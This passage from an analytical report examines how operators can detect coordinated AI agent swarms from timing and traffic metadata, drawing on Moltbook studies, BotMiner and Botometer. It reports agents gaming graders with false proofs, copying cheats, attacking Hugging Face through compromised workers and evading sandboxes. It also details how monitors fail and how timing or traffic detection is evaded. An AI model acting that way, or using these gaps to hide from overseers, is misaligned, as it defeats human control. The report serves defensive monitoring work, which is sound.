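Suppose a monitor checks every T minutes and raises an alarm after n suspicious checks in a row, and a person then needs R minutes to respond. In the worst case, the response comes n × T + R minutes after the first false proof. If the sweep through the 34 problems is evenly paced, saving half of them requires a response within 13.5 minutes. If the person needs ten minutes and one suspicious check triggers the alarm, the monitor must check more often than every 3.5 minutes. Requiring two suspicious checks in a row, to reduce false alarms, halves that interval.

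More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A monitor that checks a swarm every three and a half minutes makes 411 checks a day. If 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, monitoring 100 swarms produces about 41 false alarms a day, compared with 2.4 for hourly checks. One person would need nearly seven hours to review those 41 alarms at ten minutes each.

The counts also become too small to be useful. In three and a half minutes the honest swarm produced 2.3 accepted solutions on average, and the cheating swarm would have produced 4.4. An alarm set at four or more would go off by chance in about one in five checks of the honest swarm. A monitor this fast has to watch for an event that should almost never happen, such as an accepted solution to an open conjecture, rather than a modest change in the total.

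Human responses can also be too slow. Even under OpenAI's planned rule for its most severe alerts, a pause could take about an hour, more than twice as long as the whole sweep. When behaviour spreads this fast, software has to act first, and a person can review the action afterwards.

As a mild first step, the library could hold back any proof of an open problem until it passed a second check, while releasing other solutions immediately. The hold would begin as soon as a proof was accepted, without waiting for a periodic check. This would delay genuine breakthroughs, but they are rare enough for the delay to be tolerable. Vaid similarly recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

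Keeping the held proofs out of sight matters. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting the cheat from the record stops the spread, though deletion seems likely to work better than a note.

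The Next Web reports that Paglieri and colleagues are sceptical of relying on better graders, because agents can look for new flaws faster than people can fix them. They also point out that other agents could detect the exploit through the same library and messages that spread it. Cutting off communication at the first alarm would also have silenced the agents that objected, so pausing new acceptances is probably the better response.

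### The same patterns in wanted cooperation

Much of the metadata would have looked the same if prover-theta had discovered a powerful and legitimate technique. Agents would have opened its file, saved the method and solved several problems in quick succession, and the file would have become a hub in the record of library reads. DeepMind built the library so that useful techniques would spread this way.

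Such patterns were common in Anthropic's experiments with swarms told to collaborate, even when nothing was wrong. Its 45 bug-hunting agents built tools and specialised without being assigned to, and found 266 security flaws when they ran on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Agents that worked separately found 21, though they used about a quarter as much computation and searched fewer places. DeepMind's swarm also split into groups with different roles, so specialisation doesn't distinguish the two swarms, but Anthropic's found flaws at a roughly constant rate, unlike the sudden sweep in DeepMind's run.

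In one version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic deliberately created a hub by naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it. The communication graph would resemble the one around the coordinator on OpenAI's July board.

Heavy activity also doesn't show that agents are working together. With 80 agents on the game, swarms running on two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Agents running on some newer models completed most of their changes by rarely touching one another's files. A monitor that used activity as a measure of coordination would have ranked these swarms in the wrong order.

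Agents can also converge on one target for innocent reasons. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small lock file, which kept the agents on different tasks while there were many separate bugs to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. The entropy of their targets would have dropped to nearly zero, just as it would in a coordinated attack. Carlini solved this by changing the test so that agents met different bugs.

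Wanted and unwanted behaviour can occur in the same swarm at the same time. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine Claude agents shared findings on a forum and code in a common store while looking for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, they reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Some agents also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the teacher. All the agents had access to the same forum and code store, so a graph of who used them could not separate the honest work from the gaming.

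Good results don't show that a swarm is behaving well either. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a study in which teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

Anthropic caught and disqualified the gamed entries. It also tested the agents' best methods on tasks the agents had not seen, where the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. An operator can apply the same idea to a swarm's output without reading any messages, by sending a random sample of accepted work to a second grader that does not share the first grader's flaws. With 34 false proofs among the 71 in DeepMind's library, a random sample of five would have included at least one false proof about 97% of the time.

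## Moltbook: telling agents' own activity from human direction by its timing

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, outsiders didn't know who had launched each agent or what instructions it had, whereas DeepMind's researchers knew both about their own agents. Within days, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion, invented a secret language and declared humanity obsolete. People were behind at least some of this, though many observers took it for emergent group behaviour.

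Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that owners install on their own computers and configure with text files describing the agent's personality. OpenClaw wakes the agent on a regular schedule, called its heartbeat. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

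Every post and comment on Moltbook is public and usually shows its author and time, so anyone can measure the whole population from outside. By contrast, only OpenAI and the investigators it invited had access to the record of its July board.

### What the public record shows

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, collected between 27 January and 6 October. Much of the activity follows the same statistical patterns as on human forums. Most posts get little response while a few get thousands of comments, and the rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age. Upvotes follow a different pattern. On Reddit, a post with twice as many comments tends to have about twice as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it tends to have only about 73% more.

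In Moltbook discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies is typically three, whatever the size of the discussion. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. They found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that only 3.3% of links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Because most links are one-way, a group of agents that kept answering one another would stand out in a communication graph of Moltbook.

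Comment volume is a much worse baseline, because bots flooded some posts with repetitive comments. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 such posts, which were 0.8% of the total but held about half of all the comments collected.

Sudden changes across the population often came from changes to Moltbook's rules or instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the traffic with 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. On 8 February, Moltbook restricted what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. From the traffic alone, the drop in posts would look as if thousands of agents had agreed to post less, but the direction came centrally, through an edited instruction file.

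Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and have since fallen by more than 90%. Meta agreed in March to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Dada's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reported that existing users could stay for now. Moltbook is still running. In early October its agents were writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

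### Scoring the gaps between posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting on their own schedule from agents that a person was prompting. The data covered the first two weeks, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. An agent that posts when its heartbeat wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while an owner who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

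coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Dividing by the mean makes agents that wake at different intervals comparable. Li left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, and required at least five posts per agent. Li classified agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous.

Here are two invented agents:

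| | Agent K | Agent L |
|---|---|---|
| Times of posts | 00:00, 04:00, 08:30, 12:00, 16:30, 20:00 | 00:00, 00:15, 00:30, 10:30, 11:00, 20:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 10, 0.5, 9 |
| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.13 | 1.26 |

Agents K and L each wrote six posts in 20 hours, so counting messages could not distinguish them. Li's rule uses only the author and time of each post, and it classifies K as autonomous and L as human-influenced.

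Most agents (82%) had posted too rarely to classify. Of the remaining 9,838, 15% counted as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced and 30% as ambiguous.

### Why an automated agent can look irregular

An agent that wakes on a regular schedule may still post irregularly, because it decides at each wake-up whether to post. If it posts with the same probability p every time, its expected score over a long record is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its wake-ups therefore scores about 0.71, which is ambiguous. To count as autonomous, an agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. Random skipping keeps the score below 1, so it could explain many of the ambiguous agents but few of the supposedly human-influenced ones.

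Changes to the platform can raise the score. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook shortened the time between wake-ups from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks. An agent that posted at every wake-up for one day before the change and one day after it would score about 1.2 without any human prompting.

A security breach also took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for four days before the outage and for a week after it, the one long gap would raise its score to about 1.6. Li describes discarding gaps of under one second, but not the gap caused by the outage. In two windows of a few days each after the restart, 48% and then 39% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15% for the whole period. Li attributes the lower overall figure to irregularity that short windows miss, but the outage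 and the new schedule probably account for part of the difference.

Li uses the same outage as the main test of the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 37% overall, and concludes that human-run agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. The test is also partly circular, since an agent that posted both before and after the outage may look irregular only because of that gap. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, although the stated start and end are 68 hours apart.

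Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active and found that 99 had irregular timing, although their speed showed that they were automated. One acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures combine posts with comments, so they do not test Li's rule directly, but they show that a program working in bursts can have highly irregular timing without a person operating it.

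### Why a regular agent can still be following orders

An owner can direct an agent without interrupting its schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners use configuration files to set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics. An agent told to promote a cryptocurrency at every wake-up would still have even gaps between its posts.

The best evidence from owners is a survey in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026). Of 53 people whose agents were active on a regular schedule, about two-thirds reported changing their agent's set-up at least weekly. The sample is small and consists of owners whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts, so the share could be lower among ordinary owners. Still, it is hard to call these agents autonomous just because they post on schedule, since timing can at best show whether a person triggered a post, not who chose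 its content.

Nobody has published a set of Moltbook posts with reliable labels for which ones a person prompted, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown. Li checked the timing classes against other signals for support, but found no significant association with promotional language or with the profiles of the agents' owners. An experiment in which owners log every prompt would resolve much of this uncertainty, and Li recommends controlled tests of that kind.

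### The viral episodes

Li traced six themes that the press and public had read as signs of emergence to the first post or comment containing related keywords. Li attributes four of them mainly to people: claims of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, anti-human manifestos, and cryptocurrency promotion. Li attributes a fifth, agents' talk of "my human", to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

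None of the six started with a clearly autonomous agent, but this result is not decisive. Li could classify only four of the first posters by their timing, three as irregular and one as ambiguous. Only 15% of all classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time.

Li also took it as a sign of human origin if a type of content lost more than half its share after the outage, reasoning that such content had depended on owners who now had to reconnect. Anti-human posts fell the most, from 0.43% of content to 0.06%. But "my human", which Li attributes to the instructions, fell almost fourfold, more than claims of consciousness did, so a steep fall doesn't distinguish human prompting from other causes.

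More direct evidence of human involvement came from outside the timing data. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who used a security hole in the site's database to post under an agent's credentials. Li also cites an analyst who found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Li is probably right that people staged much of what made the headlines, but the timing scores add little evidence for this.

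Moltbook's public metadata listed the agent as the author of the impersonated post, so a communication graph built from it would have shown the wrong sender.

### Many accounts, few operators

De Marzo and colleagues recount that the security company Wiz used the same database hole to find that about 17,000 people had registered 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Most of those agents did nothing. By October, the number of agents that had posted or commented was only about 12% of the number registered.

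Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms, which seems to contradict Wiz's finding. They based this on 106,916 accounts on the social network X that were linked to agents' profiles, almost all of them to just one agent each. However, 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts. The two findings also cover different populations, since Wiz counted every registration. Neither shows how many people were behind the active agents.

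Similar names can suggest that a set of agents has one owner. Among 22,020 agents in the first part of the data, Li found 6,823 whose names fit a batch pattern, such as a shared word followed by different numbers. Some of these batches could be chance matches on a popular word.

Comment timing gave a much stronger sign of shared control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script.

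The conclusion is plausible, though fast comments alone would not support it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about half of first comments arrived within a minute of the post, so unrelated automated accounts must often comment within seconds of one another. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post, so it is harder to explain by chance why their comments came so close together. Their comments were more varied in content than those of a typical account, so a search for copied text could easily have missed the connection found from their timing. Li acknowledges that this variety could also mean the accounts had several operators.

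### Coordination that comes from shared software

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, searched more broadly for synchronised activity in 30 days of data on 11,874 agents. They counted an episode whenever at least five agents acted on the same post within ten minutes, and found 5,479 episodes, which lasted about four minutes on average. They then linked agents that took part in the same episodes to form a coordination network.

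Agents with the same software and the same feed can easily meet this definition by accident. Moltbook had about 15,000 active agents a day in early February. If each checked the feed every 30 minutes, about 5,000 would do so in any ten minutes, and a post at the top of the feed would meet the definition if only one in 1,000 of them commented. Excluding accounts linked to the platform cut the number of coordinated posts in the comparison from 5,479 to 2,375. The number of episodes ranged from 2,058 to 7,485, depending on the minimum number of agents and the time window used in the definition.

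Mukherjee and colleagues do not present these episodes as proof of manipulation. They note that harmless communities can produce the same pattern, and that the study's labels rely partly on Moltbook's own spam flags, which nobody checked by hand.

Repeated activity distinguishes a shared operator from a shared schedule better than a single burst does. A shared operator repeatedly brings the same accounts together, as on Li's 877 posts, while the participants should keep changing under a shared schedule, which brings together whichever agents happen to be active. An observer can count how often each pair of accounts appears together and compare that with the number expected from their activity levels, without reading any comments.

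### How early the operators could have been noticed

A simpler check, comparing each account's comment count with the platform's own limit, would have flagged the four accounts sooner. Moltbook's instructions had limited agents to 100 comments a day since 31 January. If the four accounts spread their comments evenly over 5 February, even the slowest passed that limit in about ten minutes. Finding that the accounts belonged together would have taken longer, because the evidence was that they repeatedly appeared on the same posts.

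Li reports that the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Other heavy commenters then appeared with different gaps between comments, including one that usually waited three seconds. A detector tuned to the 12-second gap would have missed them. About 39% of the comments in Li's full data had no author listed, which rules out any test that compares accounts.

When an apparent swarm has one operator, blocking that person's access may stop all the accounts at once. But common ownership doesn't prove that a person directed the activity. OpenAI launched every agent on the July board but did not assign any of them to attack Hugging Face. Li's method would not have helped there, because those agents worked continuously and had no heartbeat that a human prompt could interrupt.

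## Botnets on computer networks: finding infected machines that behave alike

Li linked four Moltbook accounts because they kept commenting on the same posts. Security researchers have applied a similar idea to botnets for almost two decades. A botnet is a group of infected computers, or bots, that run malicious software and take orders from an operator over a command channel. Bots typically send spam, flood websites with traffic or break into more machines. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) describes a botnet of 1.3 million television boxes that secretly rented out their owners' internet connections.

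Early botnets mostly received commands through chat rooms, where defenders could search the text for them. Operators then moved to ordinary web traffic, which most networks let through, and to encrypted messages between bots. Defenders could no longer count on reading the commands, but bots running the same program still contacted their operator in much the same way. *CoCoSpot* used features such as the lengths of successive messages to recognise over 88% of the command traffic from more than 20 botnets, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. However, it relied on labelled examples, which nobody has for a new botnet.

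### How BotMiner joins traffic with actions

Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008) introduced *BotMiner*, a method that needs no examples of known botnets. They reasoned that bots in the same botnet communicate in similar ways and do similar harmful things. Few innocent machines meet both conditions, though many meet one.

BotMiner monitors the edge of a network and records the time, duration, addresses and size of each connection, or flow. It groups a day's flows from one machine to one destination and summarises them using four measurements: flows per hour, packets per flow, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Networks send data in small units called packets. For each measurement, BotMiner counts how often the value falls into each of 13 ranges, so each summary has 52 numbers.

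A clustering algorithm then groups similar summaries. It first forms rough clusters using only the mean and variance of each measurement, then divides each cluster using all 52 numbers. Those numbers don't include the destination's address, so two bots that report to different servers can still end up in the same cluster.

Separately, BotMiner logs suspicious actions, such as scanning other machines, sending spam, downloading programs and trying to exploit software flaws. It clusters machines by type of action and then by details such as which port they scanned. This clustering needs some packet content, because BotMiner compares the first packet of each downloaded program. The traffic clustering uses only metadata.

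The last step compares the two sets of clusters. With every action given equal weight, as in the tests, machine h receives the score

s(h) = Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ| + Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Cₖ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Cₖ|

Here the A's and C's are the action clusters and traffic clusters that contain h. Each fraction is the number of machines in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. The first sum covers pairs of action clusters of different types, such as scanning and spam, and the second covers every pairing of an action cluster with a traffic cluster. BotMiner keeps only machines whose score is above a threshold, then groups them by the action clusters they share and whether they share a traffic cluster.

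### An example with six machines

Suppose an office has six machines, three of them infected, and each contacts only one destination.

| Machine | Flows per hour | Packets per flow | Bytes per packet | Bytes per second | Suspicious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (infected) | 12 | 8 | 110 | 90 | Scans port 445 |
| 2 (infected) | 12 | 8 | 112 | 88 | Scans port 445 |
| 3 (infected) | 11 | 9 | 108 | 92 | Scans port 445 |
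| 4 (weather app) | 12 | 8 | 115 | 95 | None |
| 5 (technician) | 40 | 60 | 700 | 20,000 | Scans port 445 |
| 6 (web browsing) | 35 | 55 | 750 | 22,000 | None |

Clustering by traffic groups machines 1 to 4, because the weather app on machine 4 contacts its server about as often as the bots contact theirs. Clustering by action groups machines 1, 2, 3 and 5, because the technician is using machine 5 to test the network's security. Each cluster includes an innocent machine that can't be identified from that cluster alone, but only the infected machines, 1, 2 and 3, are in both.

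Machine 1 scores 3/5, or 0.6, because three machines are in both of its clusters and five are in at least one. Machine 5 shares its traffic cluster with machine 6 and scores 1/5, or 0.2. Machine 4 gets no score because it did nothing suspicious. But if the technician installed the weather app, BotMiner would wrongly put machine 5 in the group.

### How well it worked in tests

Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007, when between 638 and 878 machines were active each day. They added recordings of eight botnets to one day of this traffic, one botnet at a time, by giving each bot the address of a randomly chosen machine. BotMiner found all eight botnets and 372 of their 374 bots.

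Over the ten days without added botnets, it flagged 14 groups containing 37 machines, an average of 3.7 machines a day, or about 0.5% of those active on an average day. Gu and colleagues had checked with two other botnet detectors that the campus traffic was clean, so they counted all of these as false alarms. If each group took ten minutes to review, one person could get through an average day's false alarms in about 15 minutes.

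The detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of the bots the recordings did not include the suspicious actions.

| Botnets | Bots | Found | Source of the suspicious actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five botnets run in controlled networks | 20 | 19 | Recorded with the traffic |
| Chat-based botnet captured in 2004 | 259 | 258 | Assumed |
| Storm and Nugache, both peer-to-peer | 95 | 95 | Observed in separate runs |

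For 354 of the 374 bots, the test shows only that their traffic clusters well enough to be joined with actions a defender has already detected. It covered both halves of the method for the other 20.

The false alarms also suggest that action clustering did much of the filtering. BotMiner logged thousands of suspicious actions a day, but in ten days it found only 26 clusters in which two or more machines had acted alike. Combining these with the traffic clusters left 14 false alarms. Traffic similarity may have removed so few because machines contact many destinations. On the first day, machines averaged 227 traffic summaries each, so two machines could easily share a traffic cluster by chance.

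### Randomised timing and other weaknesses

An operator can try to hide a botnet by making each bot wait a random time between contacts. In one test botnet, the waits ranged from zero to ten minutes, and BotMiner still found all four bots. If all waits in that range are equally likely, the gaps have a coefficient of variation of 0.58, which is ambiguous under Li's rule for Moltbook. But each bot still makes about 12 contacts an hour, give or take two, and the random waits do not change the size of its messages.

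*Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) similarly recommends studying the whole distribution of gaps, because random delays weaken a regular pattern without removing it. Bots that also vary their message sizes or imitate normal users are harder to find, and Gu and colleagues concede that this limits every detector based on traffic. An operator can also delay an attack for days after sending the order, so that the order and the attack don't appear in the same day's data, but this makes the botnet slower and less useful.

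BotMiner also cannot find a lone bot, because it ignores action clusters with only one machine. Most of its false alarms were pairs of machines. Ignoring pairs would remove those false alarms, but BotMiner would then miss any real pair. The smallest botnets in the tests had four bots, so it is unclear how many real pairs BotMiner would find.

Legitimate software can also make machines behave alike. Combining traffic with actions works best when innocent similarities in each have separate causes, as with the weather app and the technician. A software update can cause both kinds of similarity, since many machines contact the same server and download the same program. Gu and colleagues traced many of their false alarms to program downloads from websites missing from their list of popular sites.

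Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server, so their communication graph may have no hub. BotMiner grouped all the Storm and Nugache bots without looking for a hub, because bots of each kind contacted their peers in a similar way. The lack of a hub is a bigger problem for those trying to shut a botnet down. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that Sality had been active since at least 2003 and had no single server for the authorities to redirect. The authorities and the security company CrowdStrike had to use the botnet's own peer-to-peer design to cut off more than 15,000 machines.

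### Encrypted traffic and unfamiliar networks

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used only the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets to identify which of ten language models was answering, with 97.7% accuracy. For teams of two to five AI agents, they identified which of ten kinds of task the team was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from a single agent, accuracy was 67% to 78%, depending on how the team was organised. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when they trained the classifier on teams whose members talked directly to each other and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse.

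Malicious activity is harder to recognise than a task. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' traffic on 20 tasks, three of them malicious, and tested 13 existing classifiers. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also have been 90% accurate, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven classifiers missed more than half of the malicious runs.

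Attacks on websites stood out in that test because they produced unusual connections. Writing malicious code and evading a sandbox looked much like ordinary programming, and four classifiers missed every such run. One of the better classifiers caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. At that rate it would raise about 210 false alarms among 20,000 harmless agents, though 20 malicious runs are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely.

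Detectors often do badly on networks they were not trained on. Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE and TCH-Net*, trained a detector for botnets of household and industrial devices on five public datasets. They measured it by its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.83 on traffic from the datasets used in training, but averaged 0.56 when they held back each dataset in turn and tested on that one. A stripped-down version that could not tell attacks from normal traffic scored 0.60, so 0.56 is very poor. Five other detectors averaged even less, between 0.39 and 0.47.

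This can happen even when the two networks are not very different. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared two datasets, from 2017 and 2018, that contain the same types of attack. One detector trained on the 2017 data found only 24% of the attacks in the 2018 data, although nearly all of its alarms were for real attacks.

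*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) attributes such failures to shortcuts, which are quirks of a recording that happen to match the labels. For example, a timestamp setting might identify an app perfectly in one dataset and be switched off in another. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Shortcut in Generalization* that the measured performance of existing methods also depends on what the training and test data have in common.

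BotMiner is probably less vulnerable because it clusters each network's own traffic every day and has no stored model of what a botnet looks like. However, its rules for suspicious actions are fixed and would need rewriting for AI agents. Doing without labels is not enough protection either, since *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors trained without labels also lost much of their accuracy on new datasets.

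### Why similar traffic is weak evidence among AI agents

Similar traffic can reveal infected machines in an office because people normally use their machines differently. But copies of one model with the same tools and similar tasks produce similar traffic even when they are not in contact. Since Pouryousef and colleagues could identify the model and the task from traffic, clustering agents by traffic would probably group them mainly by model and task. Using several models may not solve this problem. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents also behaved alike in 16 set-ups that mixed models, although it measured their behaviour rather than their traffic.

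The strength of a signal can be measured as a likelihood ratio, which is the share of group members that show the signal divided by the share of non-members that do. If every bot in an office shows a traffic pattern and 1% of the other machines do, the ratio is 100. In a population of AI agents that all show the pattern, the ratio is 1, so the pattern doesn't help identify group members.

Suspicious actions can still be informative when all the agents share a traffic pattern. Suppose an operator runs 20,000 copies of a model and 1,200 of them have joined a message board, about as many as METR found on the July board. If half of the members and 1% of the others take a suspicious action, a detector that looks for that action flags 600 members and 188 others, so 76% of the flagged agents are members. Also requiring the shared traffic pattern does not change this percentage, because every copy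 shows it.

This depends on choosing actions that innocent agents rarely take. BotMiner would classify the port sweep of 27 June at OpenAI as suspicious, but the agents were taking a hacking test in which some scanning was normal. A better rule would flag agents that scan anything other than their assigned target. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) combines traffic and actions on a single computer in a rule that flags any program that looks up a language model's address and then starts a command shell. That rule would find unapproved agents on office computers, but it would be useless in a swarm of coding agents, which do this all the time.

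Hugging Face's detection in July also combined several weak signals, but it did not depend on finding other machines that behaved alike. BotMiner's comparison across machines could help in such cases, because one agent's odd action may be a mistake, but the same action by 50 supposedly isolated agents needs a common explanation. That explanation could still be innocent, such as a fault in the task they were all given.

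Traffic data could become somewhat useful again if the operator compared each agent's traffic with that of other copies doing the same kind of task and clustered only the differences. The repeated downloads of the July board's long listing were one such difference, because an agent that had never found the board had no reason to make them.

BotMiner, as Gu and colleagues configured it, would have discarded this evidence because the July board was on OpenAI's own package server. To reduce the workload, it ignores connections between machines inside the network, which made up about 90% of the campus flows. It also ignores traffic to popular websites, so operators can evade it by hiding commands on one. The agents did something similar when they made compromised workers fetch commands from a public Hugging Face dataset.

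### Agents that adapt or divide the work

Bots in one botnet run a fixed program, and BotMiner relies on them doing the same things. AI agents can divide the work, as they did in July, when some searched for credentials and others coordinated. BotMiner could find each subgroup whose members act alike, but it would miss an agent that was the only one doing its task. Stanley also expects swarms to vary their timing and phrasing while pursuing one goal, which would make them less repetitive than older automated attacks.

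Hijacked agents may be especially hard to detect from traffic. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) argues that an agent stealing data through its approved tools looks the same on the network as one doing its job. The argument is plausible, but the paper's experiment adds little support. A program that scores how regularly a machine contacts a server gave zero to all 11 kinds of simulated traffic, including two that imitated botnets. Those two scored zero because the 60-second recordings contained too few connections for the program to analyse.

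Combining the two kinds of evidence also delays detection, because the detector has to wait for a suspicious action. BotMiner analyses a day's data at once, which is far too slow to catch cheating that spreads in 27 minutes, as it did in DeepMind's mathematics swarm. That cheating also went through a library the agents were supposed to use, so there may have been no suspicious network action to find.

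The July attack developed slowly enough that a daily analysis could have helped. If at least two agents reached outside websites on 8 July, an analysis at the end of that day could have grouped them almost 53 hours before the first data disclosure at Hugging Face. A list of permitted sites would have been about a day faster, but it would not have shown how many agents were doing the same thing.

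## Coordinated accounts on social media: from judging single accounts to judging groups

BotMiner groups machines that behave alike rather than judging each one on its own. In research on social media manipulation, early methods mostly tried to decide whether a single account was a bot, here meaning an account run by a program, according to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020). Methods that look for groups became common later.

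The most popular tool, Botometer, came from Indiana University. It compared more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, such as its posting rate, with those of accounts already labelled as bots or people, and returned a score from 0 to 1. Researchers usually picked a cut-off and counted every account above it as a bot.

### Real people with high bot scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Some accounts belonged to German and US politicians, some were bots, most of which described themselves as bots, and the rest came from a set that Botometer's makers had labelled. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser weighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots. At a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German parties had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and about 80% of the bots were not flagged. When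 the human accounts were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

Because of the base-rate problem, Botometer could produce these results while wrongly flagging only a small share of human accounts. The 41% figure implies that this share was about 2.5%. If only 1% of all accounts were bots, 92% of the accounts flagged at the same rates would be human.

This makes it very hard to use such scores to measure how common bots are. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call the practice circular, because choosing a sensible cut-off requires an assumption about the share of bots, which the study is supposed to measure. They applied the 0.76 cut-off to followers of seven German parties in May 2019, and it classified 51.8% as bots. The earlier study had put the share at 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. They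 then checked 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once.

They also checked 121 accounts that another study had counted as bots in a debate about vaccines. They found that 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, while the other five were harmless automated accounts, including one that posted research jobs. Botometer flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter in April 2018 but 0.4% by May 2019, possibly because its makers had added the members to its training data as examples of people.

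Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians' accounts that scored above the cut-off and found partial automation plausible for only one. They accept that a later version of Botometer performed better overall. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) also criticises how researchers in this field select data and train their models.

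Gallwitz and Kreil go further and say they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious bot posing as a person. Their evidence against the published bot counts is strong, but it supports this claim less well, because a bot that imitates a person well could pass a manual check. They also examined only accounts that Botometer had flagged, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer missed most bots.

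Even perfect bot detection would miss many campaigns, because the evidence often appears only when several accounts are compared. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) uses account names as an example. People change their Twitter names for ordinary reasons, but in March 2017, 23 accounts took the same name within five days. That name had been in the news almost two years earlier because of an offensive post. Another six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides.

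### From a shared trace to a cluster

Pacheco and colleagues describe a general method for building a coordination network of accounts that behave alike. It doesn't need labelled examples.

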